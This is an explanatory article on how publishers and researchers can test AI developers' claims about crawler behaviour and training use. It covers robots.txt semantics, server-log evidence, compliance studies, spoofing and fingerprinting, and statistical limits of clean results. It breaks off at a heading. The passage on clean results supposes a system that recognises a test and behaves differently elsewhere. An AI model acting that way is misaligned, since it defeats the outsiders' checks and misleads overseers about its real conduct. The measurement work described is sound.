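# How Outsiders Can Check AI Developers' Claims About What Their Systems Do

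## What developers promise and what outsiders can observe

AI developers publish rules for their own systems, called stated policies, that cover which web pages their programs will fetch, which text stays out of training, and who may use a finished model for what. Nobody outside the company can watch the whole system at work, so publishers, researchers and regulators who want to check whether it follows a stated policy have to rely on the requests a web server receives, the answers a chatbot gives, and whatever documents the company chooses to show them.

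OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tells advertisers that "crawling will stop immediately" if a site's robots.txt disallows access. Crawlers are programs that fetch web pages automatically, for training data or for a search index, and robots.txt is a file in which a site owner asks them to stay away from some or all pages. A site owner can test OpenAI's promise by disallowing its crawlers from one directory, waiting, and checking the server's log for requests to that directory. Continued requests from OpenAI's crawlers would contradict the promise. An absence of requests would be consistent with it, but wouldn't show that the crawlers obeyed the rule, because they might not have visited the directory anyway. The main difficulty is establishing that any requests came from OpenAI and that the crawler had a fair chance to read the new rule before making them.

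### Rules on access, use and deployment

An access rule governs which pages a developer's programs fetch. Google says its common crawlers, including the Googlebot that feeds its search engine, "always respect robots.txt rules for automatic crawls." Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises that its bots honour robots.txt and "will not attempt to bypass CAPTCHAs", the puzzles sites use to tell people from programs. Access rules are the easiest promises to check from outside because every fetch leaves a trace on someone else's server.

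A use rule governs what a developer does with text it already has, above all whether the text enters training. Anthropic's page about ClaudeBot, its training crawler, explains that a block signals that "the site's future materials should be excluded" from training datasets. So a page that ClaudeBot collected in March can stay in the training data after a block in April without breaching the policy. The statement also doesn't cover copies obtained in other ways, and Anthropic's *Model training notice* lists datasets that the company buys, finds openly available or obtains by agreement. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive raised the same problem with a newer opt-out that four developers support. He said the companies have not promised to avoid third-party scrapers or Common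 Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A publisher therefore can't prove that a developer broke its use rule just by proving that an article was in the training data.

A deployment rule governs who may use a model and for what. Anthropic has a Usage Policy, and the training notice gives a glimpse of its enforcement, since conversations "flagged for violating our Usage Policy" are among the material listed for training. Such a policy mostly binds customers. A customer who misuses the model has broken the rule, but the developer has broken its word only if it also promised to block that use or to keep that customer out. A test has to aim at the developer's half of the bargain: a request that the model should refuse, say, or an account that should not get in. (Some of the answer, such as which customers have an exemption, sits in company files that no test request can reach.)

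### What a web server records

When a program fetches a page, the server writes a line to its log. Here is an invented one:

```
2026-12-01T09:14:22Z  203.0.113.7  AS64500
GET /drafts/notes.html  200  "compatible; GPTBot/1.4"
```

The text in quotation marks is the User-Agent, the name a visiting program sends to identify itself. GPTBot is OpenAI's training crawler, but any program can send that name. Using another program's User-Agent is called spoofing. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) measured crawler compliance on 36 websites at their university and attributed some apparent violations by bots that otherwise complied to spoofing.

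203.0.113.7 is the IP address to which the server sends its reply. A sender who wants to receive the page cannot invent an address, so the address is a check on the name, and OpenAI publishes lists of the addresses that each of its bots uses. AS64500 is the ASN, the registered number of the network the request came from. It is less specific than the address but can be traced to the organisation that runs the network. The time shows whether the visit came before or after a change of rules, the path (/drafts/notes.html) shows which page the program requested, and the status code 200 means that the server delivered it.

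### How robots.txt works

Martijn Koster, a software engineer, devised the robots.txt convention in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, made it a formal one in 2022. A short file might read:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/press/

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
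```

Each block, called a group, lists one or more crawler names and then the rules for those crawlers. *RFC 9309*, the standard by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, requires a crawler to follow the group that names it and to use the asterisk group only if no group does. When several rules match a path, the longest one applies, so GPTBot must stay out of /archive/ but may read /archive/press/.

GPTBot may also read /drafts/. The ban on that directory is in the asterisk group, which applies only to crawlers without a group of their own, and GPTBot has one. The log line above is therefore not a violation, though it looks like one. Site owners who forget this rule will accuse crawlers that followed the file.

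Koster and colleagues leave room for other innocent explanations. A crawler may work from a saved copy of the file, normally for up to 24 hours, so a fair test of OpenAI's "immediately" disregards the first day. If a server answers the request for robots.txt with an error in the 400s, such as "forbidden", the crawler may treat the file as missing and fetch anything on the site. A security filter that blocks a bot from every page, including robots.txt, can therefore cancel the owner's rules. After an error in the 500s, the crawler must instead assume that everything is off limits. Anthropic similarly warns against blocking its IP addresses, because that stops its bots from reading the file. Koster and colleagues also write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and compliance is voluntary.

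The last group in the sample is new, and it is a use rule even though it appears in robots.txt. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed it on 30 October 2026 in the draft *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. It needs no new grammar because it puts the name of a purpose where the name of a crawler normally goes. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF, but Cooper (2026) argued in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that adoption by the largest search and AI companies might still make it the standard in practice. She also noted that it covers training but not search or the use of pages while a model is answering.

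Testers cannot tell from a site's logs whether a training crawler respects the signal. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, explains that a compliant crawler still requests the page because the preference applies only after the fetch. Anthropic began recognising the signal on the day of the proposal and is gradually extending it across its services. OpenAI promises support "in the coming months" in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, and Sasson gives 1 February 2027 for Microsoft and early 2027 for Google. In November 2026, Anthropic was therefore the only one of the four companies with a commitment in force to sites that relied on the new group alone.

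### Training crawlers, search crawlers and user-triggered fetchers

One company may run several programs and make different promises about each. A training crawler collects text for training models. A search crawler builds the index that a search engine or chatbot uses to find pages. A user-triggered fetcher requests a page in response to a chatbot user's prompt.

| Developer | Training | Search | Fetching for a user |
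|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User; robots.txt rules "may not apply" |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User; honours robots.txt |
| Google | No separate crawler; site owners use the name Google-Extended in robots.txt | Googlebot | Google-Agent and others, outside the promise for common crawlers |

As the right-hand column shows, a visit from Claude-User to a page that robots.txt closes to it contradicts Anthropic's policy, but the same visit from ChatGPT-User does not contradict OpenAI's current policy. It might have done so before 9 December 2025, when OpenAI removed wording that had put ChatGPT-User under robots.txt along with the other two bots, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Testers therefore need to save the policy as it stood on the day of the visit. Google's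 *Changelog* records frequent small revisions of this kind, including a July 2026 correction that removed a stray semicolon from a published User-Agent. Before the correction, a script that searched logs for the exact published text would have missed the real bot.

Separate crawler names do not always mean separate fetches. When a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use one crawl for both search and training. When a site bars GPTBot but admits OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI still receives the text, and only its internal handling keeps that text out of training. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a site can use Google-Extended to refuse both the training of Google's Gemini models on its pages and grounding, in which retrieved pages are supplied to a model as it answers. Google sends no requests under that name, so site owners cannot tell from their server logs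 whether the company honors the refusal.

### What each level of access to a model shows

For anything the logs don't show, outsiders have to get evidence from the model or its developer, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much access the developer gives them.

With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. This suits deployment rules, since the tester can send a forbidden request and see how the model responds. It is less useful for checking use rules, because a chatbot that recites a paragraph from a blocked site may have learned it in training, or a fetcher may have just retrieved the page or a copy of it.

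Some developers also release token probabilities. A language model writes in short pieces called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. A tester can run a passage through the model and see what probability it gave each token in the passage. The usual score is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, which is low when the model predicted the passage well. Models tend to score lower on text from their training data. Membership inference uses this tendency to make a statistical guess, from a model's behaviour, about whether a given text was in its training data. But formulaic or much-quoted text also scores low, whether or not the model trained on that copy.

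A model's weights are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A tester with a copy can compute any probability the model assigns, study its internal workings and train it further, without the developer's filters or usage limits. However, the weights do not include a list of the documents used in training, and a copy does not prove that the public service runs the same model.

Company records (crawl logs, lists of datasets, customer accounts) are the most direct evidence of what entered training or who received an exemption. Anyone who reads them still needs to find out whether they are complete.

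### Turning a promise into a test

Outsiders can test a stated policy once it is restated to rule out an event they could observe. "We respect robots.txt" is too loose. If a site's robots.txt bars GPTBot from /archive/ except /archive/press/, a testable version is that, starting 24 hours after the rule is posted and as long as the server delivers robots.txt normally, no request for the barred pages will come from GPTBot's published addresses. The tester then looks for such a request and, on finding one, asks how often one would appear if the developer were following the policy.

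Checking rules about how developers use data takes more steps of inference. Suppose a blocked page contains a random twelve-digit number. If the page stayed out of training, the model should have at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of guessing the number on the first try. A correct guess would be strong evidence that the text reached the model. To conclude that the developer broke its promise, the tester must also rule out that the model fetched the page live, that the text came from a copy elsewhere, and that the developer crawled the page before the ban.

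A false positive is a report of a violation that didn't happen, and the false positive rate is how often a test makes this mistake when the developer kept its word. A false negative is a violation that the test misses. When violations are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most accusations wrong. If a developer trained on 20 of 1,000 blocked documents, a test that catches 60% of the real cases and has a 5% false positive rate would flag 12 documents correctly and 49 wrongly, so about four in five of the flagged documents would not have been in the training data.

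How much evidence a tester needs depends on the wording of the promise. Google's "always" is a universal claim, so one violation refutes it, provided the tester has ruled out spoofing, a saved copy of the file, a misread group and the other innocent explanations. Even then, a single bad fetch among millions could be a bug that the company fixes the same day, so it gives very little evidence of how often violations happen or whether anyone intended them.

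### How much a clean result is worth

No number of clean results proves "always". They put a ceiling on how often violations can be happening. Let p be the true share of cases in which the system breaks the rule. The chance of seeing no violation in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

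The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 trials without a violation, the exact bound is 0.99%. If the system broke the rule in 1% of cases or more, 300 clean trials in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. A crawler that makes a million requests to sites with forbidden pages could still request those pages almost 10,000 times and stay under the bound. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a violation.

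If a test catches only a share s of violations, the upper bound on the violation rate after n clean trials rises from roughly 3/n to roughly 3/(ns). For a test that misses half of all violations, 300 clean trials therefore give an upper bound of about 2%.

The trials must also be independent, and web requests seldom are. If a crawler reads robots.txt once and then skips 300 pages on that site, this counts as closer to one trial than 300, and a single clean trial gives an upper bound of 95% on the violation rate, which is too high to be useful. Kim and colleagues grouped their 3.9 million logged requests into about 762,000 sessions, ending a session after five minutes without activity. Even sessions from the same bot are not fully independent, because one company setting may control them all.

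Finally, the 1% figure applies to ordinary cases only if the system treats test cases the same way. A system that recognises a test can pass it and behave differently elsewhere. Behaviour can also differ without any intent to deceive, because a crawler may handle a new site with no readers differently from a large newspaper's archive. Three hundred trials without a violation on new sites bound the violation rate only for such sites, so applying the figure to the newspaper requires a separate reason to think that the crawler follows the same procedure there.

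## Reading server logs to see whether crawlers obey site rules

Site owners can test crawlers by changing robots.txt and checking the logs to see whether the traffic changes too. Kim and colleagues did this on one of the 36 Duke University websites whose logs they studied.

### An experiment with four versions of one file

The Duke team posted four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each, from least to most strict. The first left the site largely open and served as a baseline. The second added a crawl delay, the number of seconds bots should wait between requests. The third allowed bots to fetch only one directory, and the fourth disallowed all fetching, except by Googlebot. For each bot, the team calculated a compliance ratio between 0 and 1, defined differently for each rule.

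| Rule | Compliance ratio |
|---|---|
| Wait between requests | Gaps that are long enough, divided by all gaps |
| Stay in one directory | Requests to that directory, divided by all requests |
| Fetch nothing | Requests for robots.txt itself, divided by all requests |

An invented log shows how the first ratio works. Suppose the file asks for a delay of 30 seconds and every line carries the same User-Agent:

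```
10:00:00  203.0.113.7   GET /people
10:00:30  203.0.113.7   GET /news
10:00:41  203.0.113.7   GET /events
10:01:15  203.0.113.7   GET /labs
10:01:20  203.0.113.7   GET /courses
10:02:05  203.0.113.7   GET /contact
10:07:12  198.51.100.4  GET /people
```

The gaps between the six requests from the first address are 30, 11, 34, 5 and 45 seconds. Three of the five are long enough, so the ratio is 3/5, or 0.6. The second address made only one request, so it has no gap to measure. The Duke method counts a single visit as compliance. If each such visit adds one compliant case, the bot's ratio rises to 4/6, or 0.67. With twenty single visits, it would be 23/25, or 0.92, even though the first address behaved the same way. If the tester times each address separately, a crawler could send one request from each of twenty addresses within one second and still score 1.

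A high ratio may also just mean that the bot is slow. Some bots leave half a minute between requests whether or not they have read the file. Kim and colleagues therefore compared each bot's ratio under a rule with its ratio in the baseline period, using a z-test for the difference between two proportions:

z = (p₁ − p₀) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) )

Here p₀ and p₁ are the ratios before and after the rule, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of gaps or requests used to calculate them, and p is the ratio for both periods combined. Suppose 110 of a bot's 200 gaps were long enough in the baseline period (0.55), and 175 of 250 were long enough under the crawl delay (0.70). Then p is 0.63 and z is about 3.3. If the bot's habits had not changed, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur about 5% of the time, so the increase looks like a real response to the rule.

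That reading assumes the gaps are independent. If they come in bursts of ten that are all fast or all slow, the 450 gaps carry about as much information as 45 independent ones, and z falls to about 1.0, which is unremarkable. Running one sequence on one site also means that each rule is tested in only one period. A crawler might slow down in the second fortnight because its operator changed the schedule for every site, rather than because of the rule. Returning to the open file at the end, or running the versions in a different order on a second site, would help separate the two explanations.

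Kim and colleagues found that bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and that some kinds of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked robots.txt at all. The first result needs care because the three ratios aren't on the same scale. A slow bot that never reads the file would score close to 1 on the crawl delay and close to 0 on the total ban, so it would appear to follow the easy rule and ignore the strict one. The comparison with the baseline deserves more weight than the raw ratios because it would show that such a bot behaves the same way throughout.

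### Stale copies and missing files

The ratio for the total ban also rises when a crawler re-reads robots.txt more often, because each re-read counts as a permitted request. Suppose three crawlers each fetch ten forbidden pages in two weeks. One re-reads robots.txt every hour, which adds 336 permitted requests, and scores 336/346, or 0.97. Another re-reads it once a day and scores 14/24, or 0.58. The third never reads it and scores 0. Comparing the number of forbidden pages fetched with the number from the baseline period would avoid this problem.

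Re-reading also matters because a crawler following an outdated saved copy of the file can appear to be ignoring the rules. The standard normally allows crawlers to use a saved copy for up to 24 hours, which is only about 7% of a two-week trial, but a crawler that checked once a week could follow the previous version for half of the trial. The site owner could fairly complain that the operator was careless about caching, but the crawler would have broken the new rule without having read it.

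The order of events in the log can often distinguish these cases. The sequence to look for is a successful request for the new robots.txt followed, more than a day later, by a request from the same crawler for a forbidden page. OpenAI's crawlers may add a "robots.txt" marker to their User-Agent when they fetch the file, which helps site owners identify these requests if their logs do not include paths. A missing robots.txt request is weaker evidence, because a company can fetch the file from one address and share it with crawlers at others, and someone who sorts the log by address will miss the connection.

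Server error codes can also be misread. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), a census of robots.txt files on 10,000 popular websites, first counted 715 sites as blocking every bot because they returned error 401 or 403 when asked for the file, even though such an error means that no rules apply. Correcting the mistake lowered the measured share of sites blocking GPTBot from 25.2% to 16.8%, and the share blocking OAI-SearchBot from 16.2% to 6.7%. Someone who made the same mistake while looking for violations would wrongly accuse crawlers of breaking rules on hundreds of sites.

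### Applebot and the wording of Apple's promise

Applebot, Apple's crawler, scored 0.043 in the Duke study, which looks like almost total disregard for the file. But Apple tells site owners that if robots.txt does not mention Applebot and does mention Googlebot, Applebot will follow Googlebot's instructions. A file that exempts Googlebot from a ban might read:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

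User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

Under the general standard for robots.txt, Applebot falls under the asterisk (*) rules, which barred it in the Duke experiment. Apple's stated policy, however, is that Applebot follows Googlebot's rules when a site names Googlebot but not Applebot. The experiment exempted Googlebot, so Applebot could have repeatedly fetched pages, as its low score implies, and still followed Apple's policy.

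*Apple is Using 'Applebot' to Crawl the Web for Siri and Spotlight* (Levytam, 2015) reported the same Googlebot rule ten years before the Duke paper, so Apple did not invent this explanation after the fact. An earlier outsider's advisory, reproduced in Packet Storm's *Applebot*, uses a file much like the one above and describes the crawler more harshly, as not obeying robots.txt. Apple's explanation and the advisory's description are both defensible. Applebot departs from the standard, which will surprise owners who know only the standard, but it does not break Apple's specific promise. However, Apple also says that Applebot respects "standard robots.txt directives", and a reader who stopped at that sentence would have reason to feel misled. Adding a short group that names Applebot and bars it from the site would settle the matter, because the Googlebot rule would no longer apply.

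The crawl delay raises a similar problem. Apple says that Applebot does not follow it, so a poor score on that rule doesn't contradict Apple's claims. Search Engine Roundtable noted that Apple had added this statement to an existing page, so a tester would need to know whether it was there on the day of the visits. The crawl delay is not part of the 2022 standard, so a general promise to respect robots.txt doesn't clearly include it. But Anthropic has said that its bots support the crawl delay, so ClaudeBot requests that came faster than a site's crawl delay allows would count against that commitment.

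People reading server logs can also wrongly attribute violations to Applebot. Apple's separate iTMS program, which fetches pages connected with Apple Podcasts, may use the same hosts as Applebot, and Apple says iTMS does not follow robots.txt. Counting every request from those hosts as Applebot would misclassify permitted podcast traffic as violations.

### Two new websites with a complete ban

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, avoided the Googlebot problem by using simpler files. They built two small websites and logged every request from September 2024 to March 2025. One site barred all bots with an asterisk rule, and the other barred AI crawlers by name. The researchers linked to both sites from their own pages so that crawlers would find them, and nine AI bots visited without being prompted.

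| Bot | Promise to respect robots.txt at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Yes | Obeyed |
| ClaudeBot | Yes | Obeyed |
| Applebot | Yes | Obeyed |
| ChatGPT-User | Yes | Obeyed when the researchers triggered it; made one unexplained visit without reading the file |
| PerplexityBot | Yes | Never visited |
| Bytespider | None found | Read the file and ignored it |

Amazonbot, Meta-ExternalAgent and CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl, also obeyed. Liu and colleagues say in their text that OAI-SearchBot obeyed, but their summary table leaves its result blank. Applebot's compliance is consistent with the Googlebot explanation of its Duke score, because under Apple's policy both a blanket ban and a ban by name apply to it. The sites and dates differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

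Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, is the clearest case of disobedience in either study, because it fetched the rules first. That rules out the innocent explanation that it never saw them. But Liu and colleagues found no statement from ByteDance that Bytespider respects robots.txt, so the site owner's request failed without any developer breaking its word. PerplexityBot is the reverse case, with a promise and no visits to test it on. (Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, later tested Perplexity with websites built for the purpose.)

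Finding no violations at two sites is limited evidence. Even if the sites count as independent trials, the 95% upper bound on a crawler's violation rate is 78%. The results do make it unlikely that GPTBot or ClaudeBot routinely ignored robots.txt during those months, but two sites are too few to reliably detect a fault that affects one site in fifty.

In November 2024 the researchers also asked chatbots to fetch pages from the two sites. The built-in fetchers of ChatGPT and Meta's assistant both read robots.txt first and obeyed it. Meta's documentation called its fetcher Meta-ExternalFetcher, but the requests arrived as FacebookExternalHit or Meta-ExternalAgent, names that Meta also used for collecting training data. A site owner who relied on the User-Agent to distinguish chatbot requests from training-data collection would have mislabelled the visits.

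Fetchers run by other companies did much worse. ChatGPT users can install apps that retrieve pages through these companies' servers. Liu and colleagues examined about 5,000 popular apps and found that they used 23 separate fetchers. One fetcher read the file and followed it, one had a bug that made it request the file incorrectly, one usually skipped it, and the other 20 never requested it. To the user, the retrieval appears to happen inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI's statements about GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User do not cover fetchers that other companies run. A tester who finds a forbidden page in a ChatGPT answer therefore still has to work out whose program collected it.

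### Industry counts of ignored rules

Much larger samples come from TollBit, a company that monitors bots for publishers and helps them charge for access. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday, a media and advertising trade publication, reported TollBit's figures for the last quarter of 2025 as 30% for all AI bots and 42% for ChatGPT-User.

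The rise may overstate how much the bots changed. A bot that has always ignored robots.txt might send 3% of its requests to sites that bar it in one year and 30% in the next, because more owners have added the rule. Its bypass rate would rise tenfold with no change in its behaviour. To measure changes in the bot's behaviour, a tester would follow a fixed group of sites whose rules stayed the same.

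TollBit's figures for the first half of 2026 use different denominators. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports that, on European sites, about 15% of identified page fetchers reached pages that the sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had listed them by name. The share of sites with a violation can be high even when few requests break the rule. If a bot broke the rule in one of every thousand requests, and each site received 650 requests, about 48% of the sites would record at least one violation. A single request with a forged User-Agent would also be enough for a site to be wrongly counted. Rare faults are a poor explanation for ChatGPT-User's figure, however, given the earlier finding that 42% of its requests bypassed robots.txt.

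A low count of recorded bypasses doesn't show that a bot obeys site rules, because few sites may have banned it. Only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America, and the figures for Perplexity-User are 13% and 26%. PPC Land (2026) notes that newer agents in general may have few recorded bypasses only because few site owners have heard of them.

The results may also depend on which sites are sampled. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* describes a TollBit analysis of 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. Bots ignored the rules of the median European site nearly three times as often as those of the median North American site. Grzegorz Piechota, a researcher at the news media association INMA, suggested that TollBit's mix of customers could explain some of the report's regional differences. Cloudflare's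 data do not show European publishers receiving more bot requests than North American ones, and the security company DataDome did not find the consistent gap that TollBit did. Those comparisons concern the volume of bot traffic, so they don't refute the finding about ignored rules, but they are a reason not to assume that one company's customers represent the whole web.

### How a change of wording changes the verdict

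TollBit counts any request to a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the bot's operator has promised. That definition suits a publisher who wants to know whether robots.txt keeps bots out. A test of a developer's honesty should count only requests that break the developer's own promises, and the difference matters a great deal for ChatGPT-User.

When Liu and colleagues triggered ChatGPT-User in November 2024, it obeyed robots.txt, as OpenAI's documentation then led site owners to expect. PPC Land reported that OpenAI withdrew that assurance on 9 December 2025 on the ground that ChatGPT-User visits a page because a person has asked for it. All of TollBit's 2026 data come after that change, so the forbidden visits they record are consistent with what OpenAI now tells site owners.

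The 42% figure for late 2025 is harder to classify because the old wording was in force for the first 69 days of the quarter and the new wording for the last 23. A forbidden visit is evidence against the earlier statement only if it happened under the old wording, and the quarterly total combines visits from both periods. A publisher with dated log lines could separate them and see whether the crawler's behaviour changed before the documentation did.

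By contrast, Anthropic clarified on 25 February 2026 that ClaudeBot, Claude-User and Claude-SearchBot all respect robots.txt, according to PPC Land. Perplexity's position is close to OpenAI's, since Perplexity-User generally ignores the file. Anthropic's promise is easier to test, because a single properly identified request for a disallowed page would contradict it. OpenAI's phrase "may not apply" allows ChatGPT-User to obey the file on some sites and not on others, so hardly any pattern of visits could contradict it.

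The argument for an exemption is that asking a chatbot to open a page is like using a browser, and nobody expects browsers to consult robots.txt. Publishers reply that the chatbot may deliver the content without the reader seeing the site or its advertisements. Logs can show how much traffic this dispute affects and whether a developer applies its own rule consistently, but they can't settle which side is right.

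OpenAI says that sites that block OAI-SearchBot will not be shown in ChatGPT's search answers but can still appear as navigational links. Seeing a blocked site's address in ChatGPT therefore does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise.

### Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic

In June 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued Anthropic in a California court. Anthropic had said in July 2024 that Reddit had been on its web crawler's block list since May. Reddit's complaint alleged that its server logs showed Anthropic's bots accessing the site more than 100,000 times after that statement. Anthropic replied that it disagreed with Reddit's claims and would defend itself vigorously.

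A block list is a simpler promise to test than compliance with robots.txt, because it doesn't depend on how a crawler reads a file or when it last fetched a copy. If Anthropic's crawler was still collecting Reddit pages months later, the statement was wrong, whatever the cause. The figure of 100,000 requests does not by itself establish that the crawler was still collecting pages. Spread over the ten months or so between the statement and the lawsuit, it comes to a little over 300 requests a day, which is very little for a site of Reddit's size. That rate would fit a filter that missed some requests or a few misdirected jobs better than a full-scale crawl, though even a small amount of crawling would contradict a claim that the crawler had stopped.

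Several details of each request would decide how much the total proves:

- The User-Agent matters because Anthropic's statement concerned web crawling. Fetches made for Claude users might fall outside it.
- A request for robots.txt is a normal part of obeying the rules and should not count as a violation.
- The status code shows whether Reddit delivered a page or refused the request. A refused attempt may still contradict the block list, but it gives Anthropic no text.
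- The sender's address matters because anyone can use ClaudeBot's name. Anthropic did not publish its crawlers' addresses at the time of Liu and colleagues' study, which made attribution harder for outsiders.

Anthropic would hold the matching records, including its block list with dates and the crawler's own log of what it fetched. Comparing these with Reddit's records could show whether a disputed request came from Anthropic and which program sent it. The lawsuit may never produce a public answer, because Reddit based its claims largely on its user agreement and on the alleged burden and unfairness of the scraping. A court could decide those claims without ruling on whether the July 2024 statement was accurate.

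### Rules that leave no trace in the log

Blocking bots before they reach the server removes some of this evidence. PPC Land reported that since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training crawlers and user-triggered fetchers on pages with advertisements, for domains new to its service. The block applies whether or not a bot would have obeyed robots.txt. Blocked requests never reach the site, so they don't appear in the owner's log, and Cloudflare holds any record of them.

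Server logs cannot show whether Google honours Google-Extended, the name that site owners use in robots.txt to refuse the use of their pages for Google's Gemini models. No crawler goes by that name, and Googlebot fetches the pages for search either way. The log would therefore look the same whether Google honoured the refusal or trained on the text, and collecting more data would not help. Apple likewise describes Applebot-Extended as a control over data that Applebot has already collected.

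Owners may also misjudge what such a name covers. Liu and colleagues point to some evidence that Google's control, in its original form, did not stop the company from using pages to train the AI-generated answers in its search engine. They add that the company doing the crawling can change the meaning of the signal at its own discretion. The stated policy could therefore allow a use that the owner thought was forbidden, and the requests in the log would look the same.

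To check in the log whether Google obeys a refusal, a site owner has to block Googlebot itself. Any later visit from Googlebot would then be visible, but the site might lose its place in Google's search results.

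## Identifying who sent a request

A forbidden request counts against a developer only if the developer's own program sent it. A tester may blame a developer for requests that a stranger sent under the developer's bot name (spoofing). A tester may also overlook a developer's requests because they look like a person using an ordinary browser. Evidence of who sent a request ranges from the User-Agent, which anyone can copy, to cryptographic signatures, which are very hard to forge but appear only on requests whose senders choose to sign.

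### Names, addresses and networks

Operators of unknown bots have a reason to copy a well-known bot's User-Agent, since many sites that block unknown bots let Googlebot in. A User-Agent that names a browser is no more reliable. Digiday's *WTF is a stealth crawler?* describes crawlers that present themselves as normal Chrome or connect from home internet addresses. Automated requests can also look like a person's without any deception. AI browsing agents are programs that click and type on websites for a user. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) explains that some of them run in a standard browser on the user's own computer, so their User-Agent and address look like any other visitor's.

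The log gives better evidence when a developer publishes its bots' IP addresses, because the tester can compare each request's address with the list. If the list contains the range 203.0.113.0/28, which covers 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.15, a GPTBot request from 203.0.113.7 passes and one from 203.0.113.40 fails. Some operators also support reverse DNS. The tester looks up the address's name, say crawl-7.bot.example, then checks that this name resolves to the same address. The second lookup is needed because whoever controls an address can give it any name, including another company's, but only the owner of bot.example can make the name point back to the address.

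Both checks have gaps. A developer may start using new addresses before it updates the list, so a mismatch is worth rechecking a week after the visit. A site behind Cloudflare may log Cloudflare's address instead of the visitor's. A match shows whose machine sent the request, but not who caused it. Anyone can ask ChatGPT to open a page, so a site owner could fill a log with genuine ChatGPT-User visits.

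When an operator publishes no addresses, the ASN can still help. The Duke team, whose compliance experiment used the same kind of logs, looked for bots that sent over 90% of their traffic from one ASN and treated requests under the same name from other networks as probably spoofed. The rule flagged 18 bots. For Googlebot, 33 of 9,103 requests (about 0.4%) looked suspect. Removing them would barely change an estimate of how often Googlebot obeys robots.txt. But Google promises that its crawlers always obey it, so if those 33 were the only forbidden requests in the log, whether Google kept its promise would depend on whether they were spoofed.

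The 90% rule can err in several ways. Suppose a crawler's name appears on 1,000 requests, 950 from one network and 50 from another. The rule flags the 50, but they may be genuine if the developer rents extra machines from a second cloud provider. If the split is 850 to 150, the rule flags nothing, even if a stranger sent all 150. The rule also misses a stranger who rents machines from the same provider as the developer, because their requests share an ASN. If the real crawler seldom visits and an impostor sends most of the traffic, the rule can flag the real crawler instead of the impostor.

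### Fingerprints of software

The way a program connects to a server can also help identify it. Before a browser and a server encrypt their traffic, the browser sends an unencrypted message, the Client Hello, that lists the encryption methods and optional features it supports. Different software sends different lists. Kang, Jeong and colleagues explain in *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) that a method called JA3 turns these details into a short code, and that its successor, JA4, first sorts the optional features because Chrome shuffles their order. Most of the connections they recorded had JA4 codes beginning "t13d1516h2", which describes a TCP connection to a named domain using version 1.3 of TLS, the web's encryption protocol, with 15 encryption methods, 16 optional features and support for HTTP/2.

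A TLS fingerprint of this kind can expose a false User-Agent. If the User-Agent names Chrome but the Client Hello is that of a Python library, Chrome didn't send the request. To check requests that name GPTBot, a tester could collect Client Hellos from OpenAI's published IP addresses and compare later requests with them. A match would be only weak evidence that GPTBot sent a request, because many programs share the same networking software. The fingerprint can also depend on the computer. Kang and colleagues found that their agents fell into two groups that listed encryption methods in different orders, probably because only some of the host computers had hardware for one of the methods.

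Once a page has loaded, a script on it can collect a browser fingerprint, which includes screen size, fonts, number of processor cores and many other details. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which browses from the company's cloud machines, has a distinctive fingerprint. Wang and colleagues recorded a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, recorded the same values on different websites, so the pattern isn't specific to one experiment.

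Inconsistencies within a request can also help identify what sent it. Kang and colleagues found that 93% of requests from AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, had two headers with conflicting information about the browser. Fayolle and colleagues found that "stealth" modes, which tools offer to avoid detection, often made the tools easier to recognise because the altered details were inconsistent with each other.

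Browser fingerprints do little to identify the programs that most robots.txt promises cover. Fayolle and colleagues classify GPTBot and ChatGPT-User as simple fetchers, which download a page without running its scripts. For these programs, a tester can examine only the IP address, the TLS Client Hello and the HTTP headers.

### How well fingerprints tell agents apart

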